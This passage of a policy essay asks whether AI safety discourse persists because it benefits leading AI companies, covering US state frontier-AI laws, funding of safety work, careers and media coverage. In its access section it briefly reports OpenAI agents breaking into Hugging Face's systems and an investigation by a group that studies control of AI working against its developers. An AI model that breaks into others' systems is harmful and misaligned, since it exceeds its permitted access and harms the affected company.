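| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, as well as the duties in the next column | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the state's running costs | As in California, but report incidents within 72 hours |
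| Illinois, SB 315 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | As in New York |

These thresholds remove most of the barrier that Vance and Sacks describe. A startup with revenue of $20 million that trains a frontier model must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts, most of which it would publish anyway to market the model. It must also report critical incidents. A startup that trains only smaller models has no obligations under these provisions.

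The compliance burden is heaviest, relative to revenue, for a developer whose revenue has just passed $500 million. If compliance costs $2 million, that developer pays 0.4% of its revenue, while Anthropic, at $65 billion, pays 0.003%. The laws therefore still favour the largest companies over a mid-sized challenger, but 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to decide which of them survives. Training costs are a much bigger obstacle. Under another bill, Illinois's SB 3444, one way for a model to qualify as a frontier model is to have a computing cost above $100 million. A firm that can pay that much can probably afford $2 million for compliance.

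According to a legal summary on JD Supra, New York's original RAISE Act counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for such models. A startup that had raised $300 million, spent $150 million of it on training and earned $10 million would have been treated like Google. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment substituted the $500 million revenue test, which exempts such a startup from the heavier duties. The amendment also helped the incumbents by cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, or about 0.0015% of Anthropic's revenue.

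The laws probably cost incumbents less than one would expect from the list of duties. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Requiring what Anthropic already does costs Anthropic little, but it costs more for a large competitor that has done less. That difference gives the barrier argument some force, but the competitor has more than $500 million in revenue, so it is not one of the small startups the critics want to protect.

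Developers that are exempt now may also lose their exemptions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. SB 53 states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation. A critic could reasonably fear that the present laws will lead to heavier ones that apply to everyone. But any advantage those laws would give the leading companies is still to come, so it cannot have helped sustain the discourse so far.

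### Licences and limits on open models

A licensing law could create a much higher barrier. If every developer needed approval before releasing an advanced model, the delay would hurt newcomers most. A startup that spends $3 million a month and waits eight months for a licence has spent $24 million with nothing to sell, while an incumbent keeps selling its approved models.

Legislators could exempt small firms from licensing too, but the exemption would be harder to defend. The usual reason for licensing AI is that a model may be dangerous, and a startup's model may be as dangerous as Google's. Publishing duties can reasonably vary with a company's revenue, but a rule meant to keep dangerous models from being released has to cover small developers. Critics therefore have a better case against licensing than against the three state laws.

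Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. A rule that required developers to monitor all use, or to withdraw a model on demand, would in effect ban the release of such models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Companies that mainly sell access to closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, would face fewer cheap competitors, and startups that build products on free models would pay more. Meta, which has released its Llama models for download, could also lose, so such a rule would divide the incumbents. The three state laws contain no such ban.

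### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

It is too early to measure how the state laws affect competition. California's took effect less than a year ago, and the other two take effect in January 2027. Economists have studied an earlier technology rule, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data and became enforceable in May 2018.

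*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, began, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and market concentration, the degree to which a few firms dominate, rose by 17%. Much of the rise came from suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gaining market share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely.

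Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 to estimate that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. Fewer apps means fewer potential challengers to the leaders, though it doesn't prove that the leaders gained customers.

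These studies show that a rule with honest public aims can favour large firms. They are better evidence about a licensing law for all developers than about SB 53, because the GDPR's main duties, like that law's, apply to small firms as well as large ones. Their percentages can't be used to estimate the effect of either law on AI companies, because a website owner can switch advertising suppliers in an afternoon, while training a frontier model takes months and a great deal of money.

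Part of this result may apply even to laws with exemptions. The websites chose to drop the small suppliers, perhaps because well-known suppliers seemed less of a legal risk. A hospital choosing between two AI models might likewise prefer the one whose developer has passed an Illinois audit. A small developer could pay for a voluntary audit, but it would then bear the cost the law had exempted it from.

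### Hype

As part of a wider analysis in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) checked whether warnings of existential risk attract investment. They asked whether investment had risen, whether the warnings had caused the rise, and whether the rise would distract from present harms.

They cite a rise in generative AI investment to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 level, but they found no evidence that talk of existential risk caused it. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the faster development that followed worried people. Investment and alarm would then rise together even if alarm attracted no investment. They also point out that some warnings don't portray AI as all-powerful. For example, a warning that a terrorist could use a chatbot to help make a biological weapon implies only that the chatbot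 has expert knowledge.

Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so one of the authors has a side in the dispute. The larger weakness is that a lack of evidence for an effect is not evidence against it. Ruling the effect out would require comparing companies that issue warnings with similar companies that don't.

An experiment offers some support for the first step of the hype argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. The existential-risk headlines raised people's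 ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.28 points in one study and 0.25 in another.

Danger stories make AI seem more capable of destruction, but investors want to know whether customers will pay for it, and people who become more afraid of AI may become less willing to invest in it. The result is also ambiguous because respondents judged how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. The stories may have convinced some of them that catastrophe was more likely without convincing them that AI was more powerful.

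Share prices would give a more direct test. If unexpected warnings regularly raised the share prices of companies that sell AI relative to those of other technology companies, that would support the hype allegation.

### Distraction

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024, designed mainly to test whether stories about AI causing human extinction distract people from bias, misinformation and job losses. If they do, people who had just read such stories should care less about those problems. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

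The existential-risk headlines mostly did not distract participants from immediate harms. In the first study, they slightly increased participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points out of 5. In the third study, the increase was 0.12 points and lost statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

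One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale, but after correction the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study repeated the question with more people and found a difference of 0.11 in the other direction, which could easily be chance. So the experiments don't consistently support the idea that extinction stories make the public care less about present harms.

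The experiments provide little evidence about newspapers, foundations or parliaments. A person can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but a newspaper's front page fits only a few stories, a foundation has a fixed budget, and a parliamentary committee that spends months on superintelligence has less time for police use of facial recognition. The experiments also measured opinion right after people read a few headlines, and years of such headlines might have a different effect.

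*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), written by campaigners at organisations that want more public engagement with AI policy, raises nearly the opposite worry. It concludes that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. The paper tested messages on 1,063 respondents and reports that public concern rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, extinction is too weak a subject to crowd out those subjects in most people's minds.

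Swoboda and colleagues cite California as evidence that talk of extinction has not crowded out laws on present harms. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses. The veto is weaker evidence now, because California enacted a frontier-safety law, SB 53, a year later. Still, the R Street Institute counts over 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures within a year, so three frontier-safety laws are a small part of the legislative agenda. Nobody knows how many laws on present harms would have passed without the talk of extinction.

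The new laws do mostly leave out present harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers and caused $20 million in damage without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, it would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53. Luccioni and LaCroix could fairly cite that gap, since the Hugging Face break-in is their main example of distraction. But legislators can regulate ordinary security failures in a separate law, and the gap shows distraction only if SB 53 made them less likely to do so.

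### Safety work in place of regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that a company may also use safety work to keep regulation away. It borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing networks dealt with copyright law. A company can use technology to put its conduct outside an existing law, or it can influence future laws.

Google's comments on a draft of the EU's AI Act illustrate the first method. The company wanted regulators to prioritize privacy-protecting techniques, including ones that train a model without collecting users' data in one place. It added that these techniques would make it difficult to give regulators the direct access to datasets that the draft required. The techniques may well protect users' privacy, but they would also have kept regulators from inspecting Google's datasets.

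For frontier models, Yew and Judge concentrate on evaluations, which are tests for dangerous capabilities. The leading laboratories have voluntarily committed to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level in these tests, so the commitments are only useful if the tests are reliable. Yet in 2024, Amodei wrote about the bill that Newsom later vetoed that the immaturity of this science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The companies thus present the tests as sound enough for self-regulation but too new for binding law. They also help fund outside research on evaluations, which makes self-regulation look more rigorous.

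The two positions are compatible, just as a smoke alarm that often goes off by mistake may justify checking the kitchen but not fining the cook. Holding both is still convenient for the companies, which makes this one of the more plausible benefits. Yew and Judge argue that people should also judge the techniques by their effect on regulation, not that the techniques fail to make AI safer.

In California, legislators cited companies' voluntary frameworks as a reason to make frameworks compulsory, so the voluntary ones did not prevent regulation. But they did shape the law, since SB 53 lets each large developer define its own risk thresholds and describe its own safeguards. The companies have a little less freedom than they would with no law, but much more than they would if the state set the limits.

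SB 3444, the Illinois bill with the $100 million definition, offers a more direct benefit. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and met certain other conditions. If a legislature passed such a bill, publishing a protocol on its website could save a company billions of dollars in court. The protection would cover every frontier developer that met the conditions, including challengers to the leading companies.

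This benefit conflicts with the benefit from barriers to entry. Voluntary safety work helps incumbents when it prevents or weakens a law, but a barrier to entry requires a law strong enough to hurt their rivals. A critic who adds the two benefits together counts both the passage and the defeat of the same bill as gains for incumbents.

### Proposals that would cost the leaders

Some well-known safety proposals would burden incumbents far more than publishing a framework does. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have reduced OpenAI's lead by stopping it from advancing while every weaker laboratory continued to work towards GPT-4's level. By contrast, a halt to new data centres, which R Street reports that some people have advocated, would limit incumbents' growth but let them keep their existing data centres, while preventing newcomers from building any.

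Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm their models cause even when they had taken every reasonable precaution. The amount they owed would grow roughly with their number of users, so the proposal would be expensive for developers of the most popular models. But a single large claim that Google could afford might bankrupt a startup. The effect on competition would depend on insurance and on how often large claims arose.

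A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field, would rule out the product that the leading laboratories are spending the most to develop. R Street also describes federal proposals that would let the government seize the assets of companies it believed to be developing such a system. OpenAI seems unlikely to benefit from these measures, which would barely affect a startup that transcribes doctors' notes.

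The benefits therefore go to different companies. Warnings about open-weight models could help the laboratories that sell closed ones, if legislators act on them. Compulsory safety frameworks favour companies that already have safety teams over large competitors that don't, and the exemptions favour startups over both. Voluntary evaluations can help the whole industry by making stricter laws seem unnecessary. The claim that testing proposals give Anthropic and OpenAI an advantage over their competitors is doubtful for startups under the Illinois law, because only large developers have to pay for audits. The claim is more plausible for large rivals that have spent less on safety, and would become plausible for startups too if a legislature required everyone to pass the same tests before release.

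## Looking for a mechanism that turns benefit into persistence

Compulsory safety frameworks may well give Anthropic an edge over large rivals that have spent less on safety. That edge can explain why people keep proposing such rules only if some of the gain reaches the people who propose them, perhaps as a grant, a job, a meeting with a senator or a story in a newspaper. The companies might also do nothing for years and step in only when the proposals start to disappear.

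| Mechanism | What varies, and lasts or drops out | Who selects | What the benefit to incumbents has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Organisations and their messages | Donors and grant-makers | Supply the money or guide the choice of grants |
| Careers | Researchers and their approaches | Employers | Pay for the jobs or guide the hiring |
| Access | Advisers and proposals | Officials, and companies that let outsiders examine their models | Buy influence over who gets in |
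| Media attention | Stories and speakers | Editors and audiences | Make helpful speakers more prominent |
| Standby support | The amount of safety discourse | AI companies | Prompt a rescue when the discourse declines |

The last column is the hardest to fill in, because a donor or an editor may favour the people who suit OpenAI without considering OpenAI at all.

### How funding can bias a field of honest researchers

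Around 1980, cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, came before most heart attacks, and some thought that suppressing it with drugs would prevent the attacks. They disagreed about how to test this. A group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and others measured whether a drug suppressed arrhythmias, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the faster method. Researchers who used it published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and it became standard even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large trial found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

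Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, use this history to show that money can bias a field without corrupting anyone in it. Morganroth recommended the same method before and after he worked with the companies, so they had no need to change his mind. Another researcher, Winkle, also began with industry funding, but the companies cancelled his contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects and started more rigorous studies. This process, which Holman and Bruner call industrial selection, requires researchers who start with different views, a system that rewards productive researchers, and a company that can choose whom to fund.

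Because a sceptic could reply that the money must have influenced Morganroth unconsciously, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 scientists whom money cannot influence. One treatment works 50% of the time and another works 45% of the time. In each round, each scientist tests the treatment that looks better so far, shares the results and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. Some scientists use methods that make the worse treatment look good. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and the newcomer copies the method of someone already there, most likely someone who runs many experiments. The company pays for extra experiments by any scientist whose method favours the worse treatment by more than a set margin.

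Even modest payments made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger payments did more damage. Differences in the scientists' methods caused some errors even without company money. But when all the scientists used equally accurate methods, the company had no basis for choosing among them, so its money had no effect. An independent funder who rewarded the most productive scientists made matters worse, because the company's grants had made the scientists it chose more productive. The independent funder did better by ignoring the experiments that the company had paid for.

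The favoured research can be good. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that a company can select scientists for the questions they ask, and that its money then lets them publish more and train more students. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) applies the idea to technology companies and adds a variant, "industrial distraction", in which a company funds sound research on other causes of a harm that its product contributes to. An AI company could similarly fund excellent work on superintelligence and none on its own computer security.

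The simulated company knows exactly how each method is biased and which result it wants. An AI company would find this harder to know, since research on the dangers of open-weight models might help Anthropic and hurt Meta. The simulation also assumes that the company chooses researchers likely to produce the results it wants, and models only the consequences. Only evidence from the AI field can show whether anyone chooses safety researchers this way.

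### Who pays for AI safety work

The figures below are in millions of dollars. They come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the charitable funding platform Manifund, as it stood on 1 November 2026. Many are estimates, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 (all catastrophic risks) | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna |
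| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 (all its causes) | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | More than a dozen donors, none of them a major AI company or its staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and from 2026 also Moskovitz |
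| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 | Various |

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplied about 72% of the 2025 total. The OpenAI Foundation is the only large funder on the list whose money comes directly from an incumbent. It gave nothing in 2025, and by November 2026 it had not published a list of its AI safety grants. If it spends what Manifund expects, it will supply about 13% of the 2026 total.

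AI companies also give directly, on a smaller scale. Manifund reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of a £27 million research fund at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and in October 2026 the chip-maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, set up a safety fund of just over $10 million in 2023. The forum made no new grants in 2026, while most other funders were expanding, and seems to be winding the fund down.

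AI companies did not pay for most of this work, but the philanthropists who fund it can own part of one. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which the company announced in May 2021. The other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic), and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who pays for one of the smaller funders. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder supported safety work, later invested $500 million. After FTX collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying its customers, according to Fortune (2025).

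People who invested in Anthropic in 2021 may no longer hold shares in 2026, and none of this shows that anyone chose grants to protect that investment. But these investors backed Anthropic partly because of the same belief that leads them to fund safety research, so it is hard to tell whether a grant that helps Anthropic comes from that belief or from their financial interest.

In October 2026, Coefficient announced that by default it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in, so that its policy grants would not depend on a financial interest. The shares go to a charity that pays for mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation"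 in an interview reported in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

Coefficient openly selects which work it funds. Its call for founders of new safety organisations, launched in September 2026, automatically screens out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so somebody who wants to study data centres' water use would need another funder. When one funder provides most of a field's money and has such a rule, the field will lean towards studying catastrophe even if every researcher is honest, much as cardiology leaned towards the quick method. That may suit companies that would rather not discuss water use. But the rule follows from what Coefficient thinks matters most, and a funder with the same views and no connection to Anthropic would adopt it too.

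There are also fewer independent selectors than the table suggests, so a group that displeased Moskovitz would have trouble replacing his money. He supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists both that fund and Coefficient among the research group's principal supporters. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists Coefficient grants of $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 on its *Funders* page.

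### When the companies' own wealth pays for the warnings

From 2027 a more direct loop is possible, in which Anthropic's financial success helps fund warnings about AI. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that price, into a charitable fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using those shares for lobbying or political giving, and mentions help for displaced workers as one possible use. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that favours causes such as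 AI safety and global health. Some of this money will surely go to people who warn about AI.

In this loop, warnings would make AI look powerful, which would raise Anthropic's valuation. Its founders and staff would give part of their gains to safety organisations, which would then issue more warnings.

Even a small effect of warnings on company valuations could matter. If warnings had raised Anthropic's valuation by only 1%, they would account for about $1.1 billion of the founders' pledge. If a tenth of that went to safety organisations, they would receive $110 million, well above the $64 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give in 2026. *AI safety philanthropic capital* forecasts $6.84 billion a year in giving to strictly defined safety work, and its core result draws on only two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders.

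But nobody has shown that warnings raised the valuation at all, and sales of Claude are a simpler explanation for most of it. Timing is a bigger problem for the critics. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the loop can have done little to sustain safety discourse so far. The loop also doesn't explain which warnings survive, since a richer field might spend its money on a campaign against Anthropic.

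TNW draws a different lesson: the budget for examining AI companies now depends on what those companies are worth. If their shares fell by half, much of the expected money would vanish, and safety organisations would have to shrink whether or not AI had become any safer. That would be evidence that the companies' success sustains the discourse. A functional explanation also requires the discourse to contribute to their success, which this would not show.

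### Growth and the Price equation

Suppose safety organisations have a combined budget of $100 million, and those whose message suits the incumbents have 20% of it. If their budgets grow by 30% a year and the others' grow by 10%, after five years they will have $74 million and the others $129 million. Their share will have risen from 20% to about 37%.

A critic who found such figures would be tempted to say that the companies' interests had shaped the field. The American geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that helps to see what the figures do and don't establish. Let z be 1 for a friendly organisation and 0 for any other, and let w be the factor by which an organisation's budget grows. If we weight each organisation by its starting budget, the change in the friendly share is

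Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The bar means an average, Cov is the covariance, and E is the average over organisations. The first term measures selection between groups and is positive when friendly organisations grow faster than the rest. The second measures change within groups and is positive when surviving organisations become friendlier.

In the example, friendly budgets grow by a factor of 3.71 over the five years, the others by 1.61, and the whole field by 2.03. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (3.71 − 1.61), or about 0.336. Dividing by 2.03 gives 0.166, which is the whole rise in the friendly share from 20% to 37%. The second term is zero because nobody changes their message.

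Now suppose instead that every budget doubles, but that organisations with about a fifth of the unfriendly money soften their message because they hope for a grant from OpenAI. The friendly share again reaches about 37%, and this time the first term is zero. A newspaper that reported only the final share could not tell the two histories apart, though in the first everyone kept their opinions and in the second some people traded them for money. Critics who say that AI companies have "bought" the field usually mean the second. Holman and Bruner's process of funding people who already agree belongs to the first. (Real accounts would also need a line for new organisations, which have no earlier budget to grow from. There are many of them in AI safety.)

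We can't tell from the equation why friendly groups grew faster. Suppose donors care only about quality, so they raise the budgets of strong organisations by 40% and leave those of weak ones unchanged. If three-quarters of the friendly groups are strong, but only a quarter of the others are, friendly budgets will grow by 30% in the first year and the others by 10%, exactly as before. The covariance is also the same, but benefit to incumbents doesn't cause it, because a strong group that attacks Anthropic grows as fast as a strong group that praises it.

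Shared belief could produce the same pattern. A donor may think that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does, and that careful companies should therefore build it first. That donor will fund organisations that agree, and their message will suit Anthropic. The way to separate belief from benefit is to look for cases where they conflict, such as Tallinn's. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, yet his grant-making priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches, several of which would cost Anthropic money. His grants match his beliefs about AI much better than they match his financial interest in the company.

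The critics also tend to miss that the unfriendly organisations in the example grew too, from $80 million to $129 million. The field would still have grown if the friendly ones had never existed. Selection in favour of incumbents would therefore explain why the field's message had tilted towards them, but not why the field persisted. To explain the persistence of safety discourse, one has to show that the field would have shrunk without the benefit, or at least that the unfriendly organisations needed the friendly ones to survive.

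### Jobs and careers

AI companies employ many of the people who study AI's dangers, and pay them well. Safety researchers vary in outlook, and the companies mostly hire those who worry about AI but are willing to help build it, because people who think nobody should build it seldom apply. Those hired then have the best models to study, publish more, and train the next generation of researchers. This process looks much like the cardiology case, and it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

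People do move along this path. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a similar move after nearly seven years at the funder. Carlsmith had led a team there that investigated whether AI would arrive soon, advance fast, matter greatly and be dangerous, and he left to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. He evidently held his views about the danger before Anthropic paid him, as Morganroth held his about arrhythmias. The OpenAI Foundation has also hired senior staff from two funders, Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences.

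The prospect of a job can also change what people say. A researcher at a small non-profit who would like to work at Anthropic in two years may hesitate to call it reckless. In Price's terms, this is change within a group, and it is very hard to measure because criticism that people decide not to write leaves no record.

The evidence that companies end up with staff who share their political interests is poor. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations supported a direct competitor's causes against those of their own bosses. If OpenAI was selecting people for their usefulness to the company, it did so poorly. It more likely hired for technical skill and got the opinions that came with it.

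People can also enter the field without going through an AI company's recruiters. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 small grants totalling $9.15 million by November 2026, and offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity. Its support makes the field less dependent on AI companies for recruits, but somewhat more dependent on Coefficient, one of BlueDot's main supporters.

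### Access to officials and to models

Legislators cannot read every proposal, and they are more likely to take up one that a large company already understands. De, Lima and Zou analysed 75 safety documents from three chatbot companies in *What is Safety?* (2026). The documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments and leave it unclear who is accountable. De and her colleagues say that such accounts often become policymakers' default framework, but their study of company documents cannot show how policymakers use them.

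Recent state laws fit the idea better than the evidence about grants or jobs does. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill before signing SB 53, and New York softened its RAISE Act before it took effect. As with the town that redrafts its parking rule until the shopkeepers stop complaining, the versions that would have cost the companies most gave way to ones they could accept.

That is probably selection in the incumbents' favour. It helps explain why the surviving laws are mild, but not why people keep warning about AI. Legislators may also have preferred the milder version because they knew developers could comply with it.

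The companies' influence with officials isn't reliable either. In 2025 Sacks, while working in the White House, attacked Anthropic, the company most closely identified with safety. If warning about AI gets a company access to officials, Anthropic should have had more access than its competitors, but it appears to have had less with that administration.

Companies also directly control access to their unreleased models and internal accidents, which outsiders can study only with their permission. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, to investigate. One Redwood researcher and two from METR worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. Redwood specialises in keeping control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, and it had a $36 million grant from Coefficient for such work. Specialists in ordinary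 computer security might have written more about the barriers that failed and less about what the agents were doing. That difference matters to Luccioni and LaCroix, who think talk of rogue agents excuses the company.

Here an incumbent, OpenAI, chose the researchers, and the choice gave them prominence. In form, this closely resembles industrial selection. But few groups have the skills for such an investigation, and a company that wanted the truth would probably have called the same ones, so this one case cannot settle the question. We would learn more from seeing whether OpenAI kept inviting Redwood after a Redwood report embarrassed the company.

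### Media attention and Chomsky's filter

The claim that AI safety discourse persists because it serves leading AI companies resembles one that the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky made about American newspapers in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988). They argued that news coverage serves powerful interests because a series of filters removes coverage that does not. The filters were owners' desire for profit, advertisers' desire for a suitable setting, reporters' dependence on official sources, organised complaints against those who stray, and anti-communism. In their account, these filters work without anyone having to conspire or lie. In a 1996 interview, Chomsky told the BBC journalist Andrew Marr that he was sure Marr believed what he said, but that someone who believed otherwise would not have had Marr's job.

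Herman and Chomsky supported this with paired comparisons. For example, they found that leading American media gave far more coverage to one priest murdered by police in communist Poland than to a hundred religious workers killed in Latin American countries friendly to the United States. This is the right sort of evidence because it identifies what the filter is supposed to have removed.

The main objection is that Herman and Chomsky documented the coverage but only inferred the filter behind it. Editors may print what suits the government because advertisers would punish them for anything else, because they share the government's opinions, or because their readers do. All three explanations predict the same coverage. Herman and Chomsky could answer that a newspaper which employs only people who share the government's opinions is itself a filter. That is fair, but they would then have to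 show that editors rejected other applicants for their opinions.

For AI, press coverage is an obvious candidate for this mechanism. Reporters quote the chief executives of large companies because the companies are large. If warnings helped Anthropic grow, and its growth made Amodei more newsworthy, then the benefit has led to more coverage of warnings. But most of Anthropic's size has other causes, and size also brings more coverage to executives who say the fears are overblown.

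Journalists also don't seem to drop warnings that would hurt the companies. Coxon's call for a pause was among the most widely reported AI stories of September 2026. Some funding supports such warnings too. The Future of Life Institute pays people who make videos and other material about AI safety, and in September 2026 it told applicants that it would prioritize content about the industry's "race-to-replace", a subject an incumbent would not choose. A stronger test would pair warnings of similar novelty from people of similar standing, with one in each pair harmful to incumbents and the other helpful, and compare how much coverage they received.

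### Would the companies come to the rescue?

If Pettit's standby selection applies to AI, the companies let others pay for safety discourse while it flourishes, and will support it with money and speeches once it fades.

If safety discourse faded, the leading AI companies could afford to revive it, but it is less clear that they would want to. No single company could restore a national debate the way a golfer can win back lost clients by rejoining the club. Each would also gain if another paid for the effort, so OpenAI might hope that Anthropic would do it. The companies would also have to see a connection between fewer warnings and lower profits, which remains uncertain even to people who study it. They might not see the change as a loss at all, because if their rivals faced no safety rules, neither would they.

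The best evidence would come from an earlier slump. Safety funding slumped in November 2022, when FTX collapsed and a charitable fund that had supported much of this work disappeared with it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* recalls that grantees had to return money. Safety discourse recovered quickly, but ChatGPT came out the same month and gave the public its own reason to think about AI. The companies' joint fund was small for a rescue, at just over $10 million, and it came late, in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, when alarm was already high.

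Corporate money has since grown, but at the wrong time for this theory, under which companies should give more when concern about AI is low. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. In June 2026 it said that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that includes the safety of AI models. Nvidia made its offer in October 2026, a few weeks after the loudest burst of alarm in years. This looks more like companies responding to public worry, or to the danger itself. A critic could reply that they might behave differently in a real slump in concern, but that has not happened yet.

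### Tests that would separate benefit from belief

The antiarrhythmic drug case suggests the most useful test. The drug companies funded Winkle while his results suited them and cancelled his contracts when they did not. His skills had not changed, so a difference in quality can hardly explain the cancellations. For AI, researchers could compare safety organisations that published something against an incumbent's interests, such as evidence that a popular model was unsafe or a proposal for strict liability, with similar groups that had not. They could check whether the first group's grants shrank over the next two years, whether its staff stopped getting offers from the laboratories, and whether officials and companies stopped inviting them. If so, and if the funders who withdrew had something to lose, the functional explanation would have the mechanism it has lacked until now. If the first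 group did as well as the second, the explanation would be seriously weakened.

The people who classify the organisations should not know how fast each one grew. They should specify which incumbent each organisation helps or harms, because "friendly to the industry" is too coarse. A group that campaigns against open-weight models, for example, would count as helpful to Anthropic and perhaps harmful to Meta. They should also record why funders turned organisations down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's administrators, for instance, do not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Such a rule could mostly exclude the companies' angriest critics, which would look like selection in the incumbents' favour even though the administrators wanted to keep the debate civil.

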